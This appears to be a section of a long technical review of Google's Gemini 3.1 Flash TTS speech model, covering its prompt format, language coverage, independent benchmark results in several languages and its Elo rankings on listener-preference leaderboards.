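The Cloud Text-to-Speech API and Replicate take the prompt and the text in separate fields, so the request at least keeps the two apart. Google has not explained whether the model receives the fields separately or joined into one text. Either way, tags go in the text field, and Replicate warns that the model may speak some untested tags aloud.

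Google changed the format in Gemini 3.8. Its guide to the newer models describes the text field as a verbatim transcript, with the style in a separate field. In the 3.8 version of Google's simplest example, the text is "Have a wonderful day!" and the style is "cheerful and friendly". In a dialogue, each turn has its own style field and speaker label, so the script no longer includes the speakers' names.

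3.8 still supports tags, but only for momentary sounds and pauses, such as a cough or a sigh. They go in angle brackets. Lasting qualities like anger or speed belong in the style field. To change the mood partway through, a writer has to split the script into separate turns, each with its own style. The lift story would need a serious turn, a whispered one and an amused one, whereas 3.1 accepts it as a single text.

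In *Gemini TTS: The Essentials*, the company Scenario (2026) tested customers' old prompting habits on 3.8. The model read "(whispering nervously)" and "speak slowly and calmly" aloud, but it neither spoke nor followed square-bracket tags like [scared]. Misplaced directions therefore fail consistently with 3.8, which makes them easier to find and correct than occasional failures.

The new format has not fully stopped the model from reading aloud the tags, which still share a field with the transcript. In one of Scenario's scripts, 3.8 said "short pause" on two takes in a row, although the same tag worked everywhere else. An unsupported sniff tag caused the model to read aloud the tags after it.

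Google has also changed its advice on long prompts. It now recommends trying each transcript with an empty style field first, and it attributes most voice drift in the new models to profiles and notes like Jaz's.

### Tests on the Gemini 2.5 models

Two research teams have measured how well speech models follow written directions. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the predecessors of 3.1, but neither tested Gemini with audio tags. Their results show where the older models struggled and are only a rough guide to 3.1.

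*NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 kinds of vocal sounds that are not words, from laughs and sneezes to sobs and lip smacks, with 50 short texts for each kind in English and 50 in Chinese. Of the 15 systems it compares, eight took tags in the text. The other seven, including both Gemini models, took a written description of the delivery that mentioned the sound.

As one check, a speech recogniser transcribed each recording, and the researchers compared the result with the text. The word error rate counts three kinds of mistake:

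$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words in the original text. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an English error rate of 58.8%, compared with 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS. In Chinese, where the researchers counted characters instead of words, the error rate was 16.5% for Flash and 7.7% for Pro.

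Flash's error rate counts extra words as well as garbled ones, and the model did not garble more than half its words. Xue and colleagues listened to the recordings and found that the Gemini models sometimes read out part of the instructions, added speech of their own, repeated the text, or laughed for so long that the recogniser wrote "ha ha ha" over and over. The formula sets no upper limit on these extra words. If a model read every sentence perfectly but, in one recording out of four, also read out an instruction twice as long as the sentence, its error rate would be 50%. Flash's English error rate also varied by about 20 percentage points across three runs of the test, as one would expect from an intermittent fault.

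*MINT-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no such problem, measuring an English word error rate of only 1.4% for the same Flash model. That check left out requests for vocal sounds, because a recogniser can mistake a correct cough or stammer for an error, whereas every text in NVV-SuperBench asks for a vocal sound. The two teams may also have worded their requests differently. Together, the results suggest that Flash kept directions separate from the transcript in most ordinary requests but failed much more often with some kinds of request.

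MINT-Bench covers a wider range of directions in ten languages, with about 1,000 items each for English and Chinese and about 300 for each of the others. Each item pairs an instruction with a text that doesn't reveal the requested delivery. For example, the text for "speak as a young child" is a polite request for a glass of juice. Easy instructions specify one quality or a simple combination. Hard ones require a change partway through, combine two conflicting cues, or describe only a situation or a character. A special group requires stammering, hoarseness or vocal sounds.

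Google's larger text model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the recordings. It gave each one from 1 to 3 points for following the instruction. A recording with the full 3 could earn one more point for sounding natural and another for being expressive. The overall score is

$$\text{score}=p\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i+n_i+e_i)$$

where *s_i* is the score for following the instruction in recording *i*, *n_i* and *e_i* are the two bonus points, and *N* is the number of recordings. The factor *p* is the share of checked recordings whose word error rate stays below a threshold for the language, so a model loses points everywhere if it often departs from the text.

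Across the ten languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 3.75 out of 5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 3.63. ElevenLabs' model scored 3.22, and the best open model, Qwen3-TTS, scored 3.19. Qwen3-TTS led in Chinese, with 3.12 to Flash's 2.95.

| Kind of instruction (English) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct description | 3.81 | 3.64 | 3.06 |
| Two qualities combined | 4.07 | 3.60 | 3.65 |
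| Change partway through | 3.54 | 3.80 | 2.50 |
| Conflicting cues | 3.25 | 3.57 | 3.30 |
| Situation only | 3.38 | 3.26 | 3.95 |
| Character only | 3.22 | 2.91 | 3.66 |
| Stammering and hesitation | 2.55 | 2.40 | 0.89 |

Both Gemini models did better when the instruction described the delivery directly than when it gave only a situation or a character. This supports Google's advice to include Director's Notes even without the rest of the template, and it casts some doubt on how well a Scene or an Audio Profile works alone. ElevenLabs showed the opposite pattern. The model that Chen and colleagues tested creates a new voice to fit the description, which probably explains its lead on characters, since Gemini is limited to a fixed set of voices.

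The judge is a Google model that ranked Google models first, so it may be biased towards them. The researchers compared its judgements with those of human listeners. In English, its agreement with the listeners' consensus was 74.8 out of 100, close to the listeners' agreement with one another, which was 77.3. In Chinese, the figures were 67.1 and 69.5. This makes the scores reasonably credible, though a small bias towards familiar-sounding speech could have gone undetected.

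Xue and colleagues' listening test offers some independent support. The 97 raters scored how well each system produced the vocal sound it was told to make, from 0 for a missing sound to 5. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.74 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.67, ahead of Qwen3-TTS at 2.15 and GPT-4o mini TTS at 1.89. The Gemini models scored highest among the systems that work from descriptions, but a score below 3 means many of the sounds were missing or poor. Across the systems, laughs, breaths, coughs and gasps generally came out well. Quiet mouth sounds such as a "tsk" were much harder, and so was crying sustained through a sentence.

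Listeners also compared recordings made with and without a request for a vocal sound, with positive scores favouring the version with the sound. In English, ElevenLabs, which took the request as a tag, scored 0.93 for expressiveness and 0.65 for naturalness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took it as a description, scored only 0.05 for expressiveness and −0.24 for naturalness.

The gap might come from the control method or from differences between the two models, because no system in the study received the same requests through both methods. Testing Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS could settle the question, since users can request a laugh with either a tag or a sentence in the style prompt.

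## Languages and accents

Google promised more than 70 languages for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, but neither its launch post nor its prompting guide lists them. Google Cloud's language table for its Gemini speech models is the closest thing to a list. It has 87 entries, each pairing a language with a country or region. English has four entries (United States, United Kingdom, Australia and India), Spanish has three, and Arabic, French, Portuguese, Mandarin and Norwegian have two each, so the table covers 77 distinct languages.

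Other websites give different totals depending on whether they counted languages or locales. "More than 70" fits the number of languages. The "80+ languages" in VoiceRadar's comparison fits the number of locales, which also rounds to 90. Replicate refers users of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to Google's full language list, which suggests that the table on Google Cloud's page covers the model, although that page names only the model's Gemini 2.5 predecessors.

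Some of the growth in languages may predate April 2026. Google had announced 24 languages for the 2.5 previews, but according to the same page, Google Cloud offers all 87 locales with the 2.5 models. Google may have added languages to the older models later, or those models may always have been able to read more languages than it advertised.

Batra wrote that Google had evaluated 24 of 3.1's languages as high quality, including Hindi, Japanese and Arabic, but gave no source. The figure probably comes from Google Cloud's table, which lists 24 locales as generally available and the other 63 as preview. Scenario offers 3.1 in only 24 locales.

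| Languages of | Generally available | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and the Americas | Dutch, English (US), French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese (Brazil), Romanian, Russian, Spanish (Spain), Ukrainian | Albanian, Basque, Belarusian, Bulgarian, Catalan, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Estonian, Finnish, Galician, Greek, Haitian Creole, Hungarian, Icelandic, Latin, Latvian, Lithuanian, Luxembourgish, Macedonian, Norwegian, Serbian, Slovak, Slovenian, Swedish |
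| South Asia | Bangla, English (India), Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu | Gujarati, Kannada, Konkani, Maithili, Malayalam, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Sindhi, Sinhala, Urdu |
| East and South-East Asia | Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese | Burmese, Cebuano, Filipino, Javanese, Lao, Malay, Mandarin, Mongolian |
| The Middle East, the Caucasus and Afghanistan | Arabic (Egypt), Turkish | Armenian, Azerbaijani, Georgian, Hebrew, Pashto, Persian |
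| Sub-Saharan Africa | None | Afrikaans, Amharic, Malagasy, Swahili |

The table leaves out seven preview locales, such as Canadian French and Mexican Spanish, that are variants of generally available languages. British English is one of the seven, even though Google's main example for the model is a London radio host.

Google calls a product "generally available" when it considers the product ready for ordinary commercial use. The label doesn't measure quality, and Google's launch posts include no quality measurements for individual languages.

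### Detecting the language and choosing the accent

A request must include a voice, but the language is optional. According to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the speech models can detect the language from the prompt. Google has not explained how. A model of the kind described in the first section would not need a separate detector, because text in Thai script would already make Thai sounds the most likely to follow.

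The Latin alphabet is a weaker clue to a transcript's language because many languages share it. The word "Pain" could be English, or it could be French for "bread". The numeral 2026 is also read aloud differently in each language. Replicate therefore advises customers to set the language explicitly, although its default is US English. A customer who enters German text without changing the default gives the model conflicting cues.

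Ding and Davaajav advise writers to request accents in the style prompt rather than by locale, even though British and Australian English have separate locale codes. They don't give a reason, but the codes are too coarse to specify many accents. One code covers the whole United Kingdom, and no code describes a French person speaking English. Setting the language to French for an English sentence would mislabel the text, but a writer can request English with a French accent in the style prompt.

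SiliconANGLE reported that the accents available at launch included "Valley" and "Southern" for American English and "Brixton" and "RP" for British English. Brixton is a district of south London, and RP (Received Pronunciation) is the traditional prestige accent of England. There was also a "Transatlantic" English accent. Meshram and Gubin promised accent control only for "major markets", without naming them, so the model may not be able to produce regional accents in all 77 languages.

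Willison tried the method on launch day with Google's prompt for the radio host Jaz. The prompt's Director's Notes place Jaz in Brixton, and its Sample Context asks for an "Estuary" accent, the broader accent of London and the south-east. Willison changed both to Newcastle, in the north-east of England, and then made a version for Exeter, in the south-west. He posted the three recordings without a written assessment.

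His test shows how little a writer has to change to request a different accent, but it is a poor test of whether the accent is accurate. The edits he describes left Jaz in a London studio, and the script still mentioned London and the tube. If the Newcastle version sounds partly like London, listeners won't know whether the model is unable to produce a Newcastle accent or was influenced by the rest of the prompt. A better test would remove the London references and ask people from Newcastle to judge several recordings.

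Google has since changed its advice. For the 3.8 models, which cover more languages, it tells developers to pick or create a voice that already has the accent, instead of using the style field for lasting changes of accent.

### Hindi and English in one sentence

Batra's test consisted of seven recordings, three in English, three in Hindi and one in a mixture of the two. One of the Hindi texts announced the launch of the model, and another began a slow, mysterious story about a wise owl in a small village. He didn't comment on the accent or pronunciation of the Hindi recordings. In the announcement, he spelled out "3.1" and "TTS" in Devanagari, the Hindi script, as a Hindi speaker would pronounce them, so it didn't test how the model reads numerals or foreign abbreviations in Hindi text.

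The mixed sentence was harder. It begins "So basically, मैं सोच रहा था" and continues with the question "audio tags kitne flexible hain?" (how flexible are audio tags?). Some of the Hindi is in Devanagari and some in Latin letters, so the script alone does not show which language each word belongs to. Batra heard no glitches where the languages met. This is encouraging, since many Indians mix Hindi and English in everyday speech, but it is one listener's impression of one recording.

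Hindi verbs agree with the gender of the speaker, so the verbs in a Hindi script have to match the gender of the chosen voice, unlike those in an English one. The sentence uses the masculine form "रहा था", but Batra gave it to Kore, a female voice.

The evidence is much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, a predecessor of 3.1. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared it with six other systems in ten Indian languages, using more than 120,000 judgements from 1,915 native speakers on 5,357 sentences. The listeners heard two anonymous recordings of the same sentence and chose the better one, or marked both as good or both as bad. They judged specific qualities, such as pronunciation and expressiveness, only after locking in that choice. No system received style instructions.

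Gemini won 70% of its comparisons, ahead of ElevenLabs v3 with 57% and Sonic 3 with 56%. It came first in nine of the ten languages and was almost level with ElevenLabs in Marathi.

The researchers also calculated separate scores for three kinds of input. Gemini led the runner-up by 61 points when numbers and abbreviations were written out as words, by 81 when the text mixed in English, and by 94 when it contained raw numerals and symbols, which Batra's spelling had avoided. For comparison, ElevenLabs and Sonic, effectively tied for second place overall, were about five points apart.

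Five of the ten languages (Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia and Urdu) have only preview status in Google Cloud's table, and Gemini came first in all five. Marathi, where the results were closest, is generally available. Google's label is a poor guide to how the model compares with its rivals, though a system can come first in a language that every system reads badly. The results may carry over to 3.1 Flash, but Anand and colleagues tested the previous generation's larger Pro model.

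### Thai words and Thai pauses

*Building and Evaluating Fixed-Voice Thai TTS from Synthetic Speech* (Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed independent figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS in a language other than English. The paper describes a Thai speech model small enough to run on a phone or similar device, trained on recordings generated by OmniVoice, an open model that covers more than 600 languages. It uses Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS as a commercial comparison.

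Thai is difficult for text-to-speech systems because a change of tone can change a word's meaning, and because written Thai has no spaces between words, so a system has to work out where each word ends. The researchers had each system read 500 sentences, transcribed the recordings with a speech recogniser adapted to Thai, and calculated the character error rate, which does not depend on word boundaries.

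A harder test used 1,531 sentences, each containing one difficult expression such as a name, a rare word or an English term. A system passed if the speech recogniser's transcript contained an accepted spelling of that expression.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | OmniVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Difficult expressions read correctly | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| Pauses in an acceptable place | 96.4% | 89.9% |
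| Recordings with at least one misplaced pause | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| Recordings with a pause inside a word | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Pauses per recording | 4.44 | 1.79 |

Gemini was better on every measure of accuracy. Its error rate was 3.3%, but the second row shows that it failed on one in five difficult expressions. An average over whole sentences hides such failures. A surname may be the most important word to a bank or a hospital, but a garbled one adds only a few wrong characters to a long line of correct ones.

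The last four rows measure phrasing in 210 long sentences. Gemini misplaced 3.6% of its pauses and OmniVoice 10.1%, partly because Gemini paused much more often. Gemini averaged 4.44 pauses per recording, so it misplaced about 16 per 100 recordings, compared with about 18 for OmniVoice. The systems differed more clearly in the worst kind of mistake, a pause inside a word, which occurred in about four of Gemini's recordings and 11 of OmniVoice's.

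In a sentence about index funds, OmniVoice paused for almost half a second in the middle of the word for "constraint" and swallowed most of the rest. Gemini read the word without a break. The recogniser transcribed the word correctly both times, so the character error rate did not reflect OmniVoice's mistake.

When scoring pauses, Pipatanakul and colleagues accepted those at any space or punctuation mark in the text, and wherever Google's text model Gemini 3.1 Pro marked a pause as natural. This would favour Gemini's speech model if the two Google models tend to place pauses similarly. No Thai listeners rated the recordings, so the study can't establish whether Gemini sounds like a native speaker.

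### Nepali with a Hindi accent

Automatic language detection can fail with Nepali because it shares the Devanagari script with Hindi, and a short text may contain few clues about which language it is in. *NepTTS-Bench* (Thapa, Ghimire and Pathak, 2026) found that Gemini often read Nepali text with a Hindi accent. The paper does not explain why, but a plausible cause is that the model was trained on much more Hindi than Nepali and defaults to Hindi.

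The benchmark has 205 sentences, most of them in pairs that differ in a single feature of pronunciation. Some pairs test whether a consonant is pronounced with a puff of breath, and others test whether the speaker drops a short vowel that is not written in Devanagari. Altogether, 180 native speakers gave 6,962 ratings from 1 to 5. The average of such ratings is called a mean opinion score (MOS).

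The researchers tested Gemini twice, once with its default input, labelled "Gemini (Hindi)", and once with special handling that they don't describe. The default version scored 3.34 and the other 3.25, placing seventh and eighth among ten synthetic voices. The best synthetic voice scored 3.55 and natural human speech scored 3.95. The margins of error overlap for most of the systems, and the listeners often disagreed with one another, so the exact order means little. The special handling also brought no measurable gain in the ratings, so it is unclear how much the Hindi accent bothered listeners.

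Gemini did much better on automatic transcription than in listeners' ratings. Its recordings had the lowest error rate when transcribed by a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper. Across the systems, however, that recogniser's error rates had almost no relation to the listeners' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 means the same order. The highest correlation for any recogniser was 0.60, which could still be chance with so few systems.

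A speech recogniser is trained to identify words across many speakers and accents, so it has to be insensitive to the differences that make someone sound foreign. It can also infer an unclear word from the rest of the sentence. A low error rate on synthetic speech therefore shows that the words are recoverable, which is necessary for good speech, but it does not test accent or rhythm.

Thapa and colleagues identify the system only as "Google Gemini Flash", without a version. It could be 2.5, 3.1 or 3.8, so their result is a warning about what to check in 3.1 but should not count as a measurement of it.

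### Languages on and off the list

*OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) covers many more languages, but it tests Gemini 2.5 Pro's preview, not 3.1. It assembles Bible recordings in 37 languages that speech researchers have tended to neglect, uses them to train small models for each language, and compares these models with OmniVoice and Gemini.

In ten of the languages, three native speakers rated each system's naturalness and clarity on a single scale from 1 to 5. The texts were 20 Bible passages, 20 sentences from Wikipedia-based material and 20 conversational sentences. The error rates in the table come from a separate set of 500 Bible passages per language. "Best rival" is the highest-rated synthetic voice apart from Gemini.

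| Language | In Google Cloud's table | Word error rate: Gemini | Word error rate: human | Rating: Gemini | Rating: best rival | Rating: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 3.7% | 7.3% | 4.88 | 4.71 | 4.14 |
| Hindi | Yes | 11.6% | 13.2% | 4.83 | 3.62 | 3.10 |
| Haitian Creole | Yes | 15.1% | 50.5% | 4.82 | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| Turkish | Yes | 9.6% | 9.8% | 4.81 | 3.33 | 3.81 |
| Telugu | Yes | 17.6% | 18.5% | 4.77 | 4.59 | 4.26 |
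| Vietnamese | Yes | 7.4% | 5.4% | 4.54 | 4.36 | 4.15 |
| Hausa | No | 12.7% | 4.1% | 4.13 | 3.72 | 4.50 |
| Shona | No | 11.8% | 16.6% | 2.92 | 3.13 | 4.26 |
| Oromo | No | 41.8% | 24.1% | 2.50 | 4.18 | 3.58 |
| Yoruba | No | 31.9% | 6.6% | 2.36 | 2.93 | 3.94 |

Listeners rated Gemini highest in six of the ten languages, above the human recordings. Those recordings were readings of scripture, and some were apparently hard to follow, since the speech recogniser got half the words wrong in Haitian Creole. The ratings are therefore not evidence that Gemini speaks Hindi, for example, better than Hindi speakers do.

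The speech recogniser's results and the listeners' ratings differed most in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe. The recogniser made fewer mistakes with Gemini than with the human narrator, but listeners gave the human 4.26 and Gemini 2.92. An automatic predictor of naturalness, trained mostly on English, was even more misleading. It ranked Gemini first in all ten languages, although listeners rated Gemini last of the systems in Oromo and second to last in Yoruba.

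Error rates are still useful for finding bad speech. Guzmán and colleagues found that lower error rates correlated strongly with higher ratings in seven of the ten languages, and Gemini had both its highest error rates and its lowest ratings in Oromo and Yoruba. A developer can use a speech recogniser to rule out some languages quickly, but needs native listeners to judge the rest.

Google Cloud's table includes all six languages in which Gemini came first, but none of the other four. Gemini's average error rate across the study's African languages was 3.9% for those Google supports and 40.6% for those it doesn't. The 3.9% figure may come from only two languages, because Swahili and Egyptian Arabic are the only ones of the 19 African entries that appear in the table. In South Asia, where the table includes far more of the languages, the two rates were much closer, at 17.1% for supported languages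 and 24.9% for unsupported ones.

A listing in the table was therefore a good sign for the 2.5 model, but the total of 77 counts Swahili and Nepali equally. Google Cloud leaves out Hausa, so the total also doesn't reflect that Gemini 2.5 Pro read the language better than any other synthetic voice in the test.

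## How listeners and benchmarks rated it

The score of 1,211 that Meshram and Gubin cited at launch comes from the Speech Arena, a ranking of speech models run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Listeners hear two recordings of the same English text without knowing which models made them, and pick one. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS has stayed near the top of that ranking, but it reportedly did much worse in a rival test where listeners choose the recording that sounds more human. A third test scores seven qualities of speech separately, and the model came first in two.

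### Who votes, and on what

Artificial Analysis runs the arena in two forms. In one, each model uses its own voices. In the other, every model copies the same recorded voices, which separates the quality of the speech from the appeal of the voice. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS can't copy a voice, so its score comes from the first form and partly reflects how much listeners like Google's voices.

Most of the votes come from a paid panel of native English speakers in the United States and Britain, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Members of the public can also vote on the company's *Speech Arena* page after listening to at least three seconds of each recording. Listeners cannot vote for a tie. The company uses up to eight voices per model, two for each combination of gender and accent (American or British), and only compares voices of the same gender and accent.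 The texts cover customer service, entertainment, general knowledge and digital assistants' replies, and some include awkward strings of letters and digits.

Artificial Analysis generates each sample once, evens out the loudness and can check the recording before anyone votes on it. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the score a poor measure of intermittent faults. If a model reads its directions aloud in one request out of fifty, listeners in the arena might never hear it.

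### From votes to an Elo score

The votes become a ranking through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Artificial Analysis reports the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, the expected share of votes for model *A* against model *B* is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

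where *R_A* and *R_B* are the two Elo scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the company fixes one model, Zonos-v0.1, at 1,000 and places the others around it.

On launch day, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was second. AgentWiki's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS vs ElevenLabs v3* put it about four points behind the leader, Realtime TTS 1.5 Max from the speech company Inworld, which would have had about 1,215. The expected share of votes for Google's model against Inworld's was therefore

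$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1215-1211)/400}}\approx 0.494$$

or 494 wins in 1,000 comparisons. To tell that apart from an even match, with the usual 95% confidence, Artificial Analysis would need about 29,000 votes between those two models alone. By August Google's model had appeared in about 3,000 comparisons against all its opponents combined.

An early version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, from the same spring, has Inworld first at 1,208, Gemini second at 1,204 and ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 third at 1,176. Given Gemini's 28-point lead over Eleven v3, listeners should prefer it in 54% of comparisons between the two, so TokenFeed was about right to write that Google's model was "edging out" ElevenLabs.

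Larger gaps in score matter more to a listener. The next table uses scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard at the start of August, when Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had 1,212.

| Opponent | Elo score | Expected share of votes for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 (first place) | 1,229 | 48% |
| Luna TTS (fourth place) | 1,205 | 51% |
| ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | 1,173 | 56% |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | 1,083 | 68% |
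| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | 68% |
| Google Chirp 3 HD | 1,051 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, December 2025 version | 1,037 | 73% |
| Google Neural2 | 882 | 87% |

The rankings support Google's claim at launch that 3.1 was its most natural speech model so far. Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS was in 59th place and 2.5 Pro in 62nd, and listeners would prefer 3.1 to either of them almost three times out of four. That is a large improvement for one generation, at least in English. The order can be quite different in other languages. The study of ten Indian languages put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of ElevenLabs v3, while English listeners put it far behind.

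### The model's place since launch

Google's model kept second place until at least June. On 3 June, Artificial Analysis's *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) announced a new leader from Alibaba, five points ahead of Gemini. Artificial Analysis's board from the same month shows the gap down to two points. In July, the newer models Simba 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus passed Gemini, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* reported it in third place.

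| Date (2026) | Score | Place | Next above | Next below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,211 | 2nd | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, about 1,215 | Eleven v3 |
| Spring | 1,204 | 2nd | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, 1,208 | Eleven v3, 1,176 |
| 3 June | 1,214 | 2nd | Fun-Realtime-TTS, 1,219 | Realtime TTS-2, 1,209 |
| June | 1,222 | 2nd | Fun-Realtime-TTS, 1,224 | Realtime TTS-2, 1,212 |
| July | 1,214 | 3rd | Simba 3.2, 1,234 | Sonic 3.5, 1,207 |
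| Early August | 1,212 | 3rd | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, 1,227 | Luna TTS, 1,205 |

These score changes don't reflect changes in the model, because listeners kept judging the same stored samples and Artificial Analysis gives a materially updated model a new entry. In August the margin of error was 13 points either way, and the resulting range of 1,199 to 1,225 includes every score in the table. Artificial Analysis estimated that the model's true rank at that point was between third and fifth.

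LLM Reference's *TTS Arena ELO*, an aggregator, recorded a higher score of 1,229 on 7 June. Artificial Analysis's June figures are 7 and 15 points lower. Artificial Analysis recalculates its scores several times a day and calculates separate leaderboards for each accent and type of text, so the aggregator may have recorded a brief peak or copied the score from a different leaderboard. Either way, the difference between 1,211 in April and 1,229 in June doesn't show that the model improved.

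Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was almost level with the best model in June but clearly behind by late November, when Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* ranked Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus first with a score of 1,349. If Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS still has about 1,212 on the same scale, listeners would choose it over the new leader in only 31% of comparisons. Its exact rank in November is uncertain.

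### The "most attractive quadrant"

Meshram and Gubin also reported that Artificial Analysis had placed the model in its "most attractive quadrant". The phrase comes from a chart in Artificial Analysis' *Compare Text To Speech API Providers*, which plots each model's Elo score against the price of turning a million characters of text into speech. The quadrant is for models that are cheap and highly rated.

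Google charges by the token, so Artificial Analysis has to convert the price. It assumes 150 words or 825 characters a minute and takes the batch price, which is half the standard one. At 25 audio tokens a second, a million characters come to

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{825}\times 60\times 25\approx 1.82\ \text{million audio tokens}$$

At $10 per million tokens, the audio costs $18.18. The text adds about 12 cents, which gives the $18.3 on the August board.

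Someone building a telephone assistant can't use the batch price, because batch audio arrives later. At standard prices the same calculation gives $36.61, which matches OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* (2026), a copy of the board from May. Artificial Analysis had apparently changed its method by June, when it listed $18.3. Gemini is a third cheaper than Alibaba's June leader ($27.59) at the batch price and a third more expensive at the standard price.

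A model can be in the quadrant even if another model beats it on both quality and price. In August, Simba 3.2 beat Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS on both, with a higher score and a price of $10 per million characters, though the margins of error for the two scores overlap. Artificial Analysis also uses a stricter category, the frontier, for models that few others beat on quality and price at once. Its three examples in late November were from Alibaba, StepFun and Speechify.

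The two-axis chart omits several things that affect a buyer's decision. Artificial Analysis separately measures pronunciation and the delay before the first sound. The chart also does not cover retakes, the 11-minute limit on recordings or any language other than English.

### Which voice sounds more human?

Design Arena, a start-up that ranks AI systems by human preference, runs a similar contest, the *Audio Realism Benchmark*, but asks which recording sounds more human. Vetted native English speakers hear two recordings of the same text and vote, and the company fits the same Bradley-Terry model to their votes.

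A third-party aggregator reported that Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS ranked 21st among 32 systems, with a win rate of 37.2% over 683 comparisons. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, chance doesn't explain a win rate that far below 50%, since the margin of error on that many votes is under four percentage points.

The model's win rates in the Speech Arena and Design Arena differ widely, but they are hard to compare because a win rate depends on the opponents. OfflineTTS reported that the model won 72.4% of its 1,890 comparisons in the Speech Arena in May. That arena still includes many old and weak systems, such as an Amazon voice from 2016 that would beat Gemini about one time in eleven, while Design Arena favours systems that people use widely or that sound realistic. The model's rankings are a better comparison, and they still differ greatly between the two arenas.

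| | Speech Arena | Audio Realism Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which recording do you prefer? | Which sounds more human? |
| Texts | Customer service, entertainment, general knowledge, assistants | Phone agents, conversations, explanations |
| Numbers | Some as digits and codes | All written out as words |
| Accents | American and British | American |
| Voices per model | Up to eight | Two |
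| Human recordings among the competitors | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 3rd of 92 (August) | Reportedly 21st of 32 |

The texts are probably an important part of the explanation. Design Arena takes them from recordings of real speech, including simulated calls to a bank, and changes the names and topics so that nobody can trace them. It keeps the hesitations, false starts and fillers, so a prompt might read "So, um, I think we, we should probably call them back." A trained announcer who read that line clearly and warmly would sound pleasant but a little odd, because people don't sound like announcers when they hesitate. A listener could easily prefer such a voice in the Speech Arena and reject it in Design Arena.

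Design Arena tests each system with one male and one female voice, according to its leaderboard page, *Audio Realism Bench*. It chooses the most conversational American voices based on the provider's own descriptions. That could hurt Google, which describes each voice in one word, only a rough guide to how it sounds. With only two voices per system, one poor choice affects half the comparisons.

The benchmark leaves out acting, including game characters and dramatised fiction, and its published method mentions no style directions. So it may have tested Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS without the feature that Google promoted most. The model might sound far more human when a developer asks for a hesitant, offhand delivery, but nobody seems to have compared that with a plain reading. Until someone does, the reported ranking is a reason for caution about using the model for ordinary phone calls and chat,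 where its high place in the Speech Arena may be misleading.

### Seven qualities, scored separately

The most detailed test of the model comes from Hume AI, a company that studies and sells emotionally expressive speech technology. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 configurations of text-to-speech systems. A configuration is a model plus the way the researchers ran it, so there were fewer than 31 distinct models. For example, the small open model Kokoro counts three times because they ran it through three hosting arrangements.

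The researchers wrote 496 prompts for 30 evaluations, grouped into seven dimensions. Each system read each applicable prompt three times, which produced 39,460 recordings, and at least three people judged each recording. Most judges answered several questions about a recording, so Hume collected 785,679 ratings. The listeners were mainly English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada, but Hume recruited native speakers of the relevant languages for the tests of foreign phrases.

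Google's three entries were Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS and the two Gemini 2.5 previews, all with the voice Kore. Ayllon and colleagues focus on the five best systems in each dimension. Where Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS missed the top five, the table gives the lowest top-five score they report as a ceiling, because the model can't have scored higher.

| Dimension | What the listeners judged | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Best system |
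|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and role fit | Audiobooks, sports commentary, stand-up comedy, casual reading, laughs and other vocal sounds | 3.97, first | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS |
| Expressiveness | Emotions, sarcasm, hidden meaning, changes of mood within a sentence | 3.64, first | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS |
| Reliability | Drug names, codes, structured data | Top five | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.89 |
| Voice identity | Whether the speaker still sounds like the same person when furious, whispering or out of breath | Outside top five, at most 3.46 | Fish Audio S2 and Sonic 3.5, 3.53 |
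| Language stability | Foreign phrases in English sentences, words with two pronunciations | Outside top five, at most 3.48 | Inworld TTS-1 Max, 3.55 |
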